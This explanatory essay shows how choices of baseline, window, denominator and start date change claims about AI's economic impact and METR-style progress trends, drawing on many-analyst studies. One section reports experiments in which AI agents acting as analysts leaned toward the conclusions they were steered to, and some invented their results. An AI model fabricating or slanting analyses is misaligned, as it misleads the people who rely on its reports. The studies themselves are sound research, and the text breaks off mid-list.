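# How the choice of baseline and denominator changes claims about AI progress and impact

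## How one set of figures supports several headlines

A baseline is what an analyst measures a result against, and a denominator is the total the analyst divides a count or an amount by to get a rate or a share. Published claims about the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) and its effects on jobs and the economy nearly always depend on one or the other. Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software was 4% of US gross domestic product (GDP) in the first half of 2025 but 92% of GDP growth, as Lichtenberg reported in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%* (2025). Two analysts can work from the same table, make no mistakes and still publish results that differ tenfold. Such differences come from what statisticians call "researcher degrees of freedom", the defensible choices open to anyone who collects, selects and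 analyses data.

A claim about a trend has five parts:

- the quantity counted, such as dollars spent, people employed or tasks completed;
- the window, the span of dates over which the analyst calculates a change or fits a trend;
- the baseline;
- the denominator, if there is one (a bare count has none);
- the scale, linear or logarithmic, on which the analyst plots the series and judges its shape.

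Short claims usually leave out some of the choices behind them, such as what is counted, the denominator or the period. In late 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that "debt is falling", and a member of Parliament complained to the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), the country's statistics watchdog. OSR's *A new definition* explains that whether debt was falling depended on which public debts Sunak meant, whether he meant cash or a percentage of GDP, and whether he meant the past month, the past ten years or a forecast. Debt as a percentage of GDP had dipped in the latest months, but only because GDP, the denominator, had been revised upward. OSR judged that an ordinary listener would instead have understood that debt was already falling or that government decisions had lowered it, neither of which was true.

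### Four years of invented figures

Suppose an economy produces 1,000 units of output in year one, and spending on a new kind of machine makes up 40 of them. Over the next three years, machine spending and total output change as follows.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component | 40 | 20 | 30 | 45 |
| Everything else | 960 | 980 | 980 | 980 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,010 | 1,025 |
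| Component as a share of the total | 4.0% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 4.4% |

A level is the size of something at a given time. In year four the component's level is 45, or 4.4% of the total, regardless of the window chosen.

A change has to be measured from an earlier date. The component has risen by 5 since year one, when it was 40, and by 25 since year two, when it was 20. Eurostat's *Glossary:Percentage change* (2021) gives the standard formula for percentage change as the later number divided by the earlier one, minus 1, times 100. The rise is therefore 12.5% from year one and 125% from year two. The second percentage is ten times the first because the rise is five times as large and the starting value is half as large. A low starting value increases a percentage change in two ways, because it makes the rise larger and is also the number the rise is divided by.

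For the same reason, a fall and a rise of the same percentage do not cancel out. The component fell by 50% in the first year and rose by 50% in the second, ending at 30, a quarter below where it began.

A change in a percentage can be reported in two ways, which people often confuse. Between years two and four, the component's share of the total rose from 2.0% to 4.4%. The difference between the two shares is 2.4 percentage points, which is an increase of about 120% relative to the first share. Between years one and four, the share rose by 0.4 percentage points, or about 10%. If a writer drops the word "points", a change in percentage points reads as a relative change.

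### Contribution to growth and share of growth

The total was 1,000 in both year one and year two, so its growth to year four is 2.5% measured from either year. The sources of that growth differ between the two periods.

A component's contribution to growth is the number of percentage points of total growth that come from it. Measured from year one, the component added 5 units to a total of 1,000, so it contributed 0.5 of a percentage point and everything else contributed 2 points. Measured from year two, the component added 25 units, so it contributed 2.5 points and everything else contributed nothing. The component's share of growth, which is its contribution divided by total growth, is therefore 20% from year one and 100% from year two. The shares differ because everything else grew only in the first year, when the component slumped, and a comparison that starts in year two leaves out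 both changes.

Official statisticians publish how much each component of GDP contributes to growth. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) gives the example of the fourth quarter of 2003, when GDP rose by 3.6% and consumer spending accounted for 2.2 percentage points of the rise. Dividing 2.2 by 3.6 gives consumer spending a 61% share of growth. BEA also says that GDP would have risen by 1.4% if consumer spending had stayed flat. That figure is a subtraction that holds every other component fixed, not an estimate of what households and firms would have done instead. People who say that a component "drove" growth are usually treating the subtraction as evidence about causes.

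Shares of growth can also fall outside the range from 0 to 100%. Suppose everything else had shrunk by 20 units after year two. The total would have risen by only 5 units, to 1,005, and the component's 25 units would have been 500% of that rise. Between years one and two the total did not grow, so the component's share of growth is undefined because calculating it would mean dividing by zero. A very high share of growth can therefore come from a boom in the component or from stagnation everywhere else, and the percentage alone does not show which. Contributions in percentage points are less misleading because they add up to total growth and stay small when the component's effect is small. Axios reported that Federal Reserve economists estimated AI spending added about 0.73 of a percentage point to annualised US growth of 2.1% in the first quarter of 2026, or about a third of that growth.

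The invented figures leave out inflation. BEA notes that components adjusted for price changes with chained dollars, now the standard US method, do not sum to the total. Simple subtraction therefore doesn't give a component's contribution, and BEA uses a special formula instead. The agency also warns that chained-dollar levels misstate a component's relative importance, especially when relative prices have changed a great deal, and gives computers as an example. Dividing the inflation-adjusted level of computing equipment by that of the whole economy is therefore likely to give the wrong share.

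### Exponential growth, doubling time and the logarithmic axis

From year two, the component grows from 20 to 30 to 45. The yearly increase rises from 10 to 15, but the growth rate is 50% both times. A quantity that grows by the same percentage in every period grows exponentially, and its doubling time stays constant.

Freiberger (2021), in *How to work out doubling time*, derives the doubling-time formula for an epidemic. Exponential growth follows N(t) = c·e^(λt), where N is the number at time t, c is the number at time zero, e is a constant of about 2.718, and λ is the growth rate. Setting N(t + d) equal to 2N(t) and taking logarithms of both sides gives the doubling time, d = ln 2 / λ, where ln 2 is about 0.693. Freiberger warns against the shortcut of dividing 100% by the growth rate. With λ at 0.33 a day, the shortcut gives three days, but cases double in 2.1 days because each day's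 growth builds on the previous day's.

From year two, the component grew by half each year, so λ is ln 1.5, about 0.405, and the doubling time is 1.7 years. From year one, it grew by 12.5% over three years, or about 4% a year, which gives a doubling time of 17.7 years. Both calculations use only the first and last values in the window. Fitting an exponential trend to all four values, by least squares on their logarithms, gives 9.1 years. The component didn't grow by 4% in any of these years; it halved once and then grew by half twice. A doubling time summarizes a fitted exponential curve, and the formula produces one even when the curve fits the data poorly.

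The choice of start date also changes measured rates of AI progress. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which it predicts a model will succeed half the time. METR (2026) found that the time horizon doubled about every 196 days over its whole series, but about every 131 days from 2023 onward.

Analysts usually draw such series on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth, N(t) = c·e^(λt), curves ever more steeply upward on a linear axis but becomes a straight line on a logarithmic one, because taking the logarithm gives ln N = ln c + λt. The line's slope is λ, and a steeper slope means a shorter doubling time.

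CDC's *Lesson 4*, from a course by the US public health agency, compares two imaginary countries that each start with a million people. Country A adds 100,000 people every year, and Country B grows by 10% every year. On a linear axis, A is a straight line and B bends upward. On a logarithmic axis, B is straight and A flattens out, because 100,000 people is 10% of A's population in the first year but only 3.4% in the twentieth. "Growth in A is steady" and "growth in A is slowing" are both accurate, because the first describes the number of people added each year and the second describes the percentage.

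The two countries are also hard to tell apart early on. Their figures are identical after one year, and after five they are 1.5 million and 1.61 million. The difference is plain after twenty years, when the figures are 3 million and 6.7 million. With noisy data and a short window, an analyst may have no good grounds for preferring an exponential curve to a straight line, though the two lead to very different long-run forecasts.

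### Three meanings of "baseline"

The word "baseline" causes confusion because different fields define it differently. OECD/IsDB's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024), written for people who evaluate aid and public programmes, uses the word only for conditions before a programme or at the beginning of a period. It has separate entries for a benchmark (a reference point, such as one based on how comparable organisations have performed), a control group, and the counterfactual (the situation that would hold if nobody had intervened).

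Other fields define "baseline" less strictly. In machine learning, Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines it as a model that serves as the reference point for judging another, typically more complex, model. Climate scientists use the word in two ways, and a single entry in *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, a glossary from the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, covers both. One is the state from which scientists measure change. The other is the "baseline scenario", a projection of emissions that assumes governments adopt no further climate policy.

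Three narrower terms distinguish these meanings. A starting point is the date and value from which an analyst measures a change. A comparator is the person, method, model or price that the analyst compares an AI result with. A counterfactual trend is an estimate of how a series would have moved without AI, often just an older trend extended forward.

How spending of 45 on the component in year four looks depends heavily on the baseline. Spending is up by 25 if the starting point is year two, but it is 15 lower than the comparator if that is a rival kind of machine on which people spend 60. With a counterfactual trend, the result also depends on what the analyst assumes would have happened without some new invention. One analyst might reason that spending halved in the first year and would have kept halving, down to 5 by year four, and so credit the invention with 40 of the 45 units. Another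 might assume that spending would have recovered to its old level of 40 anyway, and credit the invention with 5.

The counterfactual trend is the hardest of the three to check, because nobody can observe the economy in which the invention never happened. A starting point is a past observation, and others can usually examine a comparator. The IPCC says that its baseline scenarios are not meant as predictions, and notes that the older label "business-as-usual" has lost favour because the idea is hard to make sense of over a century. Extending an employment trend by three years is more modest, but it also assumes that the trend would have continued.

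### False figures, other questions and striking choices

Some claims would be wrong, such as that the component had tripled since year two, because 45 divided by 20 is 2.25.

More often the arithmetic and the choice of window are sound, but a reader applies the figure to a question it does not answer. "The component supplied all the growth since year two" explains where the recent growth came from. It does not show how much of the economy the component makes up (4.4%), or whether spending has recovered from the slump (it has, and is 12.5% above its old level).

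A writer may also pick a true figure because it is striking. For example, someone who has data for all four years may report only "up 125%", which measures growth from the lowest point in the series. Another writer might start there for a sound reason, such as the new machine first going on sale in year two. Readers cannot tell the writer's motive from the figure alone, and they rarely learn it any other way.

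OSR ran into this difficulty when it tried to define misleading statistics. It considered using the speaker's intention as a test but rejected the idea because intention is subjective and difficult to determine, and judging it would likely cause needless controversy. Under its present definition, a claim is misleading if it is accurate in itself but the wider relevant statistics would not support it. OSR gives the example of an interest rate that falls from March to April but remains higher than at the start of the year. "Interest rates reduced from March to April" is correct. "Interest rates are falling" could mislead because it relies on a single month's change, and "interest rates are at an all time low" is materially wrong.

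By that test, "spending on the component rose by 125% between year two and year four" passes because it includes the period and starting point. "Spending on the component has more than doubled" fails because it gives no dates, and the increase from year one to year four is 12.5%.

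## Why reasonable analysts reach different results from the same data

For more than forty years, economists and statisticians have studied how much results depend on the analyst's choices, mostly in research that tests hypotheses. In *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, Leamer (1983) described economists who fit many statistical models to the same data and publish the one or two they like best. He called a result fragile if small changes in the assumptions can reverse it.

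Leamer's example was whether the death penalty deters murder. He took 1950 murder rates for 44 US states and ran a regression, which estimates how one quantity varies with another while holding others fixed. When he included every variable on his list, each execution appeared to prevent 13 murders, with a standard error of about 7. He then imagined five researchers who disagreed about which variables matter. Each kept some variables and treated the rest as optional. Leamer calculated the highest and lowest estimates each could reach by dropping or combining the optional ones.

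| Leamer's name for the researcher | Variables the researcher insists on | Change in murders per execution |
|---|---|---|
| Right winger | Punishment | −22.6 to −0.9 |
| Rational maximizer | Punishment and economic conditions | −15.9 to −10.2 |
| Eye-for-an-eye | Probability of execution | −28.7 to +1.9 |
| Bleeding heart | Economic conditions | −25.6 to +12.4 |
| Crime of passion | Economic and social conditions | −17.3 to +4.1 |

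Two of Leamer's five hypothetical analysts would find that executions deter murder however they treated the optional variables. The other three could find either that executions deter murder or that they increase it, depending on how they treated those variables. Leamer concluded that any inference about deterrence from these data was "too fragile to be believed".

More data of the same kind would not have helped much. Leamer wrote the total uncertainty of an estimate as S + M, where S is sampling uncertainty and M is uncertainty about whether the model is right. S shrinks as the sample grows, but M stays the same, and the data contain no information about its size. He compared this to asking a room of volunteers to measure the width of a coin with rulers. Four times as many volunteers would halve the standard error, but a micrometer would give a more accurate width.

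Other economists objected to Leamer's remedy, the extreme-bounds method. *Sensitivity analyses of the deterrence hypothesis* applied it to well-known models of demand, production and investment in skills, and judged it inherently flawed. *What Will Take the Con Out of Econometrics?* argued that it is as arbitrary as the selective reporting it was meant to replace. According to The Incidental Economist's *Leamer’s EconTalk Interview*, the economists Angrist and Pischke later made a strong case that Leamer was right about the problem but not necessarily about the remedy.

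### How ordinary choices produce false positives

Psychologists usually call a result statistically significant if one at least as extreme would occur no more than 5% of the time when there is no real effect. A researcher who runs one test, fixed in advance, on data with no effect therefore gets a false positive 5% of the time. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used simulations to measure how much that rate rises when the researcher has options.

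They drew random numbers for groups that did not really differ, usually two groups of 20. They then ran several reasonable analyses on each sample and counted how often at least one analysis gave a statistically significant result. Each rate below the first row comes from 15,000 simulated samples.

| What the researcher is free to do | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing: one test, fixed in advance | 5% |
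| A. Use either of two related outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% |
| B. Add 10 people to each group if the first test is not significant | 7.7% |
| C. Control for gender, or let the effect differ by gender | 11.7% |
| D. Run three groups and compare any two, or all three | 12.6% |
| A and B | 14.4% |
| A, B and C | 30.9% |
| A, B, C and D | 60.7% |

If a researcher runs k independent tests at the 5% level on data with no effect, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^k. Flexibility in only four kinds of choice raises that chance to 60.7%, about the same as running 18 independent tests. With a stricter threshold of 1%, the same flexibility still gives a false-positive rate of 21.5%.

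The same paper includes a real experiment designed to reach an impossible conclusion, that listening to a song makes people younger. Twenty undergraduates listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental track. After an adjustment for their fathers' ages, the Beatles listeners were 20.1 years old on average and the others were 21.5, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.040).

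Every sentence of the short report was true, but Simmons and colleagues then published what it had left out. They had recruited 34 people, not 20, and a third group had heard a children's song. They had checked the results after roughly every ten participants, without setting a stopping point in advance. They had also asked participants many other questions, including their political orientation, their mothers' ages and how much they would enjoy eating at a diner. Without the adjustment for father's age, the gap shrank to 0.9 years and was not significant (p = 0.33).

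Simmons and colleagues blame the combination of unclear rules and a wish for a significant result, rather than dishonesty. In about 30 psychology articles on reaction times, they found that researchers' cut-offs for "too slow" ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds, and that researchers also used several other rules. Any of these cut-offs might be right, so a researcher can defend whichever one gives the better result.

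### The garden of forking paths

A researcher who runs only one analysis is still open to this criticism, as *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) explains. The paper writes T(y; φ) for the result of a test on data y under a set of choices φ, such as which people to exclude and which variables to control for. Researchers who register a plan fix φ before seeing the data, while those who "fish" try many versions of φ and report the best result. Gelman and Loken were mainly concerned with a third case, in which a researcher runs a single test but settles its details after looking at the data. The choices φ then depend on y, so the result is T(y; φ(y)).

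The 5% limit on false positives applies across all the data sets that could have come up. If different data would have led the researcher to a different, equally reasonable test, that other test adds to the chance of a false positive even though nobody ran it.

In their hypothetical example, a researcher expects Democrats to do better on a maths test framed around health care and Republicans on one framed around the military. The researcher can conclude that men are more ideological if the pattern appears only among men, or that women respond more to context if it appears only among women. If there is no real effect, but the researcher looks at both sexes and tests whichever shows the larger gap, the result will still be significant in nearly 10% of studies (1 − 0.95² = 9.75%), because it is significant whenever either of the two possible tests would have been.

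Gelman and Loken found a similar pattern in published work. One team reported that the link between men's arm size and their opposition to redistributing wealth was stronger among men of higher status. In the US data, this result became significant only after the team dropped two survey questions that fitted poorly with the rest of its attitude scale. Gelman and Loken accept that dropping the questions may have made perfect sense, but the decision clearly depended on the data.

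### Many teams, one data set

Researchers can observe this flexibility by giving many teams the same data and question. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. The data covered 2,053 players in the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain, and 146,028 player-referee pairs.

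The organisers converted results reported in other units to odds ratios, which here compare the odds of a red card for the darkest-skinned players with the odds for the lightest-skinned. The estimates ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds) to 2.93 (almost three times the odds), with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found significantly higher odds for darker-skinned players, and the other nine found no significant difference. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. Neither the teams' expertise, their prior beliefs, nor other analysts' ratings of their work explained much of the spread.

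One disputed choice was whether to control for a player's club and league. The data recorded each player's club and league at a single date, but the red cards came from his whole career. One team leader's reanalysis suggested that these controls might explain why some teams had found no significant effect.

In a larger study, *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022), 73 teams used survey data from 31 countries to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The organisers promised co-authorship to every researcher who finished, whatever they found, and required teams to submit their plans before running their models. These rules limited the incentive to find an effect and the opportunity to adapt the analysis to the data.

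The results still varied widely. Of 1,253 estimates, a little over half were not significantly different from zero, a quarter were significantly negative and 16.9% were significantly positive. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, so there were 89 conclusions in all. Teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of them, supported it in 23 and judged that the data could not test it in 12. The organisers catalogued 107 analytical decisions that several teams had made, but these and the researchers' characteristics left 95.2% of the variance in the estimates unexplained.

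### Did the teams answer the same question?

Critics reply that such studies exaggerate disagreement. The sociologists Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl reanalysed the red-card data in 2021 and argued that the teams' results differed mainly because the research question was vague. The question "Are referees more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players?" could refer to the raw difference in rates, or to the difference that remains between players in the same position and league. Teams that read it differently were estimating different quantities. When Auspurg and Brüderl defined the quantity precisely, the results fell within a narrow range.

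In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, Engzell (2023) made a similar point about the immigration study. Its teams could combine at least two measures of immigration with six measures of policy support, on topics from pensions to housing, so they were testing several hypotheses. Most of the estimates were close to zero, and much of the variation was among models from the same team. In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) put the share of variance between teams at 11.2%, which they called nontrivial, and added that readers usually take away a study's overall conclusion.

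The full range of 1,253 estimates is a poor measure of how much the teams disagreed, but the vagueness of the question does not fully explain their disagreement. Teams also interpreted similar results differently. Breznau and colleagues found that even the share of a team's tests that supported its conclusion explained only about a third of the variation in conclusions.

Nick Huntington-Klein and his co-authors tested the critics' explanation by narrowing the task in stages. In *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, 146 teams estimated how DACA, a US programme for immigrants who arrived as children, affected the probability that eligible people worked full-time. The teams had few constraints in the first round. The organisers then specified which groups to compare, and in the last round they also supplied cleaned data. The interquartile range of the estimates (the width of the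 middle half) went from 3.1 percentage points to 4.0 and then to 2.4.

The rise in the second round came partly from teams that didn't fully follow the specified design. The final estimates had lower variance than the first, but the difference was not statistically significant. Most teams roughly agreed from the start, though a few estimates were far from the rest. These results partly support the critics, but they also suggest that data cleaning, which readers of a study rarely see, is a major source of disagreement.

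### AI agents as analysts

Many-analyst studies used to take months or years to organise. Researchers can now run them with AI agents, which write and run their own analysis code. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes an experiment in which 150 agents each tested six hypotheses about financial markets. The experiment took about 25 hours and cost $1,558, or roughly $10 an agent.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, used four AI models to run nearly 5,000 analyses of three data sets: the red-card data, data from METR's randomised trial of AI-assisted programming, and data on television news and political views. They told every agent exactly what quantity to estimate, which should have removed the ambiguity that critics blame for the spread among human teams. Valid analyses of the television news data still found both positive and negative effects.

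The researchers also varied the agents' instructions, telling some that the hypothesis was implausible and explicitly encouraging others to search for supporting results. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed between these two groups by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the data set. The gap was widest for the trial of whether AI slows programmers down. However, merely telling agents that a hypothesis was plausible or implausible had a modest effect.

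An AI auditor rejected a third of the runs, some because the agent had invented its results. It rejected more than half of the runs by agents told to look for support, but the analyses that passed still leaned in the direction of the agents' instructions. An audit of each analysis on its own can't show how many others someone ran and discarded.

Other experiments differ on how easily instructions sway AI agents. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports that agents given opposing prior beliefs often reached opposing conclusions from the same data in political science, public health, psychology and biology. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), which used the immigration question, an anti-immigration prior changed the agents' methods but not their overall estimates or verdicts. The second study included only 20 runs, so its evidence that a prior leaves agents' conclusions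 unchanged is weaker than the larger study's evidence that a prior can change them.

### From hypothesis tests to claims about AI trends

The number of possible results grows quickly with the number of choices. Statisticians call one complete set of choices a specification. In the invented economy described earlier, an analyst might measure the growth of machine spending from year one or two to year three or four, either in units or as a share of the total. These three binary choices give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 specifications.

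| Window | Change in units | Change in share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 to year 3 | −25% | −26% |
| Year 1 to year 4 | +12.5% | +10% |
| Year 2 to year 3 | +50% | +49% |
| Year 2 to year 4 | +125% | +120% |

All eight results are correct, and they range from a fall of a quarter to a more than twofold rise. Nearly all the difference comes from the choice of window, and little from the choice between units and share. The number of specifications therefore doesn't indicate how much the results differ. Analysts can find that out by running all the reasonable specifications, a method called multiverse analysis.

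Someone fitting a trend to AI test scores must decide whether to include every model or only those that set records, where to start, whether to drop an outlier, whether to fit a straight line or a curve, what success rate to require, and whether to weight all tasks equally. If each of these six choices had only two options, there would be 64 possible specifications, and ten such choices would give 1,024. Even a long list of choices will probably miss some. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) notes that about a third of the 1,120 items that Bertran and colleagues recovered from their agents' analyses did not fit the categories fixed in advance.

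Trend claims often rest on few data points, so a single choice can change the result a great deal. In the invented economy, fitting the trend to all four values instead of only the first and last roughly halved the doubling time. Researchers have also not agreed on a standard specification for most AI trends, so an unusual choice does not stand out.

Analysts have usually seen the chart before they choose a baseline. Someone who notices that a line gets steeper in a particular year, and then fits a trend from that year, is making the kind of data-dependent choice that Gelman and Loken describe, even if they fit only one trend. A test for a change in slope will exaggerate the evidence if it treats that year as though the analyst had picked it in advance.

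Authors and the media then decide which results to publicise, and favouring the largest can mislead. In the red-card study, the highest of the 29 estimates was 2.93, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.11 to 78.66, too wide to establish even the direction of the effect. Twenty-six of the estimates were between 0.89 and 1.48. Extreme estimates are often imprecise, and choosing the largest tends to select for error as well as size. If 64 specifications each gave the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise, the largest would be about 2.3 standard deviations too high on average. Real specifications share much of their data, so the exaggeration would usually be smaller.

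The false-positive rates do not apply directly to many claims about AI, because those claims are descriptions rather than significance tests. "Spending rose by 125% between year two and year four" is just as true if the writer also considered seven other figures, but readers need to know whether those figures support a similar conclusion. The research on false positives applies much more directly to claims that AI caused a change or that progress has really sped up, because these go beyond description.

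Some descriptions also remain accurate under nearly any choice. Gelman and Loken say that forking paths matter much less when real differences are large and measurement error is small. METR's time horizon grew rapidly whether measured over the whole series or only from 2023, though the estimated doubling time is about a third shorter from 2023.

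## How the start date changes the measured speed of AI progress

METR's time-horizon chart is one of the best-known pictures of AI progress, and the speed it implies depends on where the trend line begins. The chart plots each AI model's time horizon on software tasks, on a logarithmic scale, against the model's release date. The points lie roughly along a straight line, which means that time horizons have grown roughly exponentially.

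METR estimates each model's time horizon from the tasks that the model solved and failed, and release dates do not enter that calculation, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. The exponential pattern over time is therefore an empirical finding and not a product of the method.

### How the earliest and latest models set the slope

Let tᵢ be the release date of model i, in years, and let yᵢ be the logarithm of its horizon to base 2. Base 2 is convenient because a rise of 1 in y is one doubling. The slope b is then the number of doublings per year, and the doubling time is 365/b days. Least squares, the usual way to fit the line, minimises the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the points and the line. Its slope is

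b = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where t̄ and ȳ are the average date and the average of the logarithms. The same formula can be written as a weighted sum, b = Σwᵢyᵢ, in which each model's weight is

wᵢ = (tᵢ − t̄) / Σ(tⱼ − t̄)²

Each model's weight in the slope of a trend line is proportional to how far its release date is from the average release date. The earliest and latest models can therefore change the slope substantially, an effect statisticians call leverage. A model released near the average date barely affects the slope, even if it lies far from the line.

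A later start date leaves fewer models in the fit, so an error in one of them can change the measured rate of progress more. Suppose seven hypothetical models came out one a year from 2019 to 2025. Their average date is 2022, and the squared distances from it, in years, sum to 28. If METR had measured the last model's time horizon at twice its true length, the fitted slope would rise by 3/28, or about 0.11 doublings a year. The same error in the 2022 model would not change the slope. An analyst who starts in 2023 has only three models, and their squared distances sum to 2, so the error in the last model raises the slope by 0.5 doublings a year. If the true rate is two doublings a year, or one every 183 days, the error shortens the measured doubling time to 173 days with seven models and 146 days with three. If all the measurements are equally noisy, the slope's standard error is 3.7 times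 as large with three models as with seven.

If an error made every model's horizon too long by the same factor, every y would be too high by the same amount, so the line would move up but its slope would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found this pattern after allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The slope could still be wrong if METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people, because the measured human times would then be too short mainly for long tasks, which matter most for recent models.

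### Doubling times from 2019, 2023 and 2024

Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon measure at METR. They reported that the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that the trend might have sped up in 2024. In January 2026, METR replaced its suite of 170 tasks with one of 228 and published doubling times from three starting points under both suites.

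| Fit starts in | Task suite | Doubling time in days (confidence interval) | Growth per year | 320 minutes becomes 167 hours in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Older | 195.8 (162 to 223) | 3.6 times | July 2028 |
| 2019 | Newer | 196.5 (not given) | 3.6 times | July 2028 |
| 2023 | Older | 165.3 (129 to 211) | 4.6 times | February 2028 |
| 2023 | Newer | 130.8 (107 to 161) | 6.9 times | September 2027 |
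| 2024 | Older | 108.9 (not given) | 10.2 times | May 2027 |
| 2024 | Newer | 88.6 (not given) | 17.4 times | February 2027 |

A quantity with a doubling time of d days grows by a factor of 2^(365/d) a year. Because d is in the exponent, modest-looking differences in doubling time become large differences in annual growth. Under the newer suite, moving the start date from 2019 to 2024 cuts the doubling time by a little more than half but raises the annual growth factor almost fivefold.

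The last column extends each trend from the 320-minute horizon that METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. The target is 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. That is 31.3 times the starting horizon, or 4.97 doublings, which take 976 days at the long-run rate, 650 days at the rate since 2023 and 440 days at the rate since 2024. Every forecast starts at 320 minutes to isolate the effect of the slope, although the fitted lines do not all pass through that point.

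The first and last of those dates are nearly 18 months apart. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5, 170 to 729 minutes, spans 2.1 doublings, or only about nine months at the rate since 2023. The interval around that rate, 107 to 161 days per doubling, also moves the date by about nine months. An analyst who picks a start date without comment can therefore shift the forecast about twice as far as either interval would.

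If horizons had grown along an exact exponential, every start date would give the same doubling time. The fall from 196 to 131 to 89 days must reflect either a real change in the rate or noise, which has more effect in a shorter window. The three figures are not fully independent, because both longer series also include the 2024 models. METR's intervals don't show which explanation is right, because they come from resampling tasks and runs. They indicate how much the estimates might differ with other tasks, but little about whether a few unusual releases skewed the trend.

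Leverage also explains why the new suite changed one doubling time much more than another. METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4, near the start of the 2023 window, fell by 35% and 57%. Its estimates for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, near the end, rose by 55% and 11%. Both changes steepened the line. METR described the result as 20% faster progress, which is roughly the fall in the doubling time, but the number of doublings per year rose by 26%, from 2.2 to 2.8. The long-run fit hardly changed, partly because METR kept its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of rerunning them on the new tasks. These three models have high leverage because nearly all the others came out much later.

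The measured speed also depends on the end date. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) estimated a doubling time of around 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. Five months later, METR's fit to data from 2024 onward gave 109 days on the older task suite. New model releases and a different calculation method probably explain why this is shorter than both of Greenblatt's yearly figures.

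Press summaries often omit the period over which a doubling time was measured. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, states that METR's original plot showed a doubling every four months. Kwa and colleagues' headline figure was seven months, and four months is close to the later estimate for models since 2023.

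### Limits at the top of the scale

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it solves. Even the newer suite had few tasks that the best models of January 2026 could not do. Of its 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, METR had measured human times for only five and estimated the rest. The newest models therefore have the noisiest horizon estimates, and those estimates can strongly affect the slope of the trend.

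One new measurement can settle very little, as with Claude Opus 4.6, which was released about two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra had forecast in January that the longest horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, a little above the long-run trend (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). METR soon estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Extending the newer suite's three trends from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6's release date gives roughly 7, 8 and 10 hours, all below METR's estimate. But the estimate's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes all three. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that METR staff warned against relying on the latest figures, and that one of them, David Rein, stressed how noisy the measurement was.

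Correcting the estimates can also change the measured speed of progress. In March 2026, METR (2026) fixed a modelling mistake that had inflated the time horizons of recent models more than those of earlier ones. The fix lowered some recent estimates by up to 20%, so the doubling times published in January were probably slightly too short.

Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite. METR added the warning along with an estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model. The 167-hour target in the table is about ten times that limit, so a later measurement from the same suite could not have shown which of the six forecasts was right.

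METR began to replace the suite's upper end in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the update, which adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. According to Newsroom America, the update shows that some capabilities are still improving exponentially and that models are weaker at judgment than at coding. In one of the new tasks, models designed evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of the designs useful. The January table still clearly shows how the start date alone changes the result, but it covers models only up to Opus 4.5, and stronger ones have followed.

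### When a later start is justified

An analyst has good reason to start later if developers changed how they build models, or researchers changed how they test them, at a known date. Someone forecasting next year's models needs the rate of progress under current methods, and GPT-2's results may be of little use for estimating it. The reason for a later start should be valid regardless of the slope it produces. METR had such a reason to start in 2023, because it had not tested any earlier models on the new suite.

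Kwa and colleagues noticed a possible speed-up from 2024 in data that ended in March 2025. The same data could not fairly test it, but later results make it much more credible. Greenblatt estimated that progress in 2025 was faster than the long-run rate, and the time horizon of Opus 4.6 was above the trend.

Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tested for acceleration more systematically. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) covers four measures:

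- the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks;
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon;
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks;
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark.

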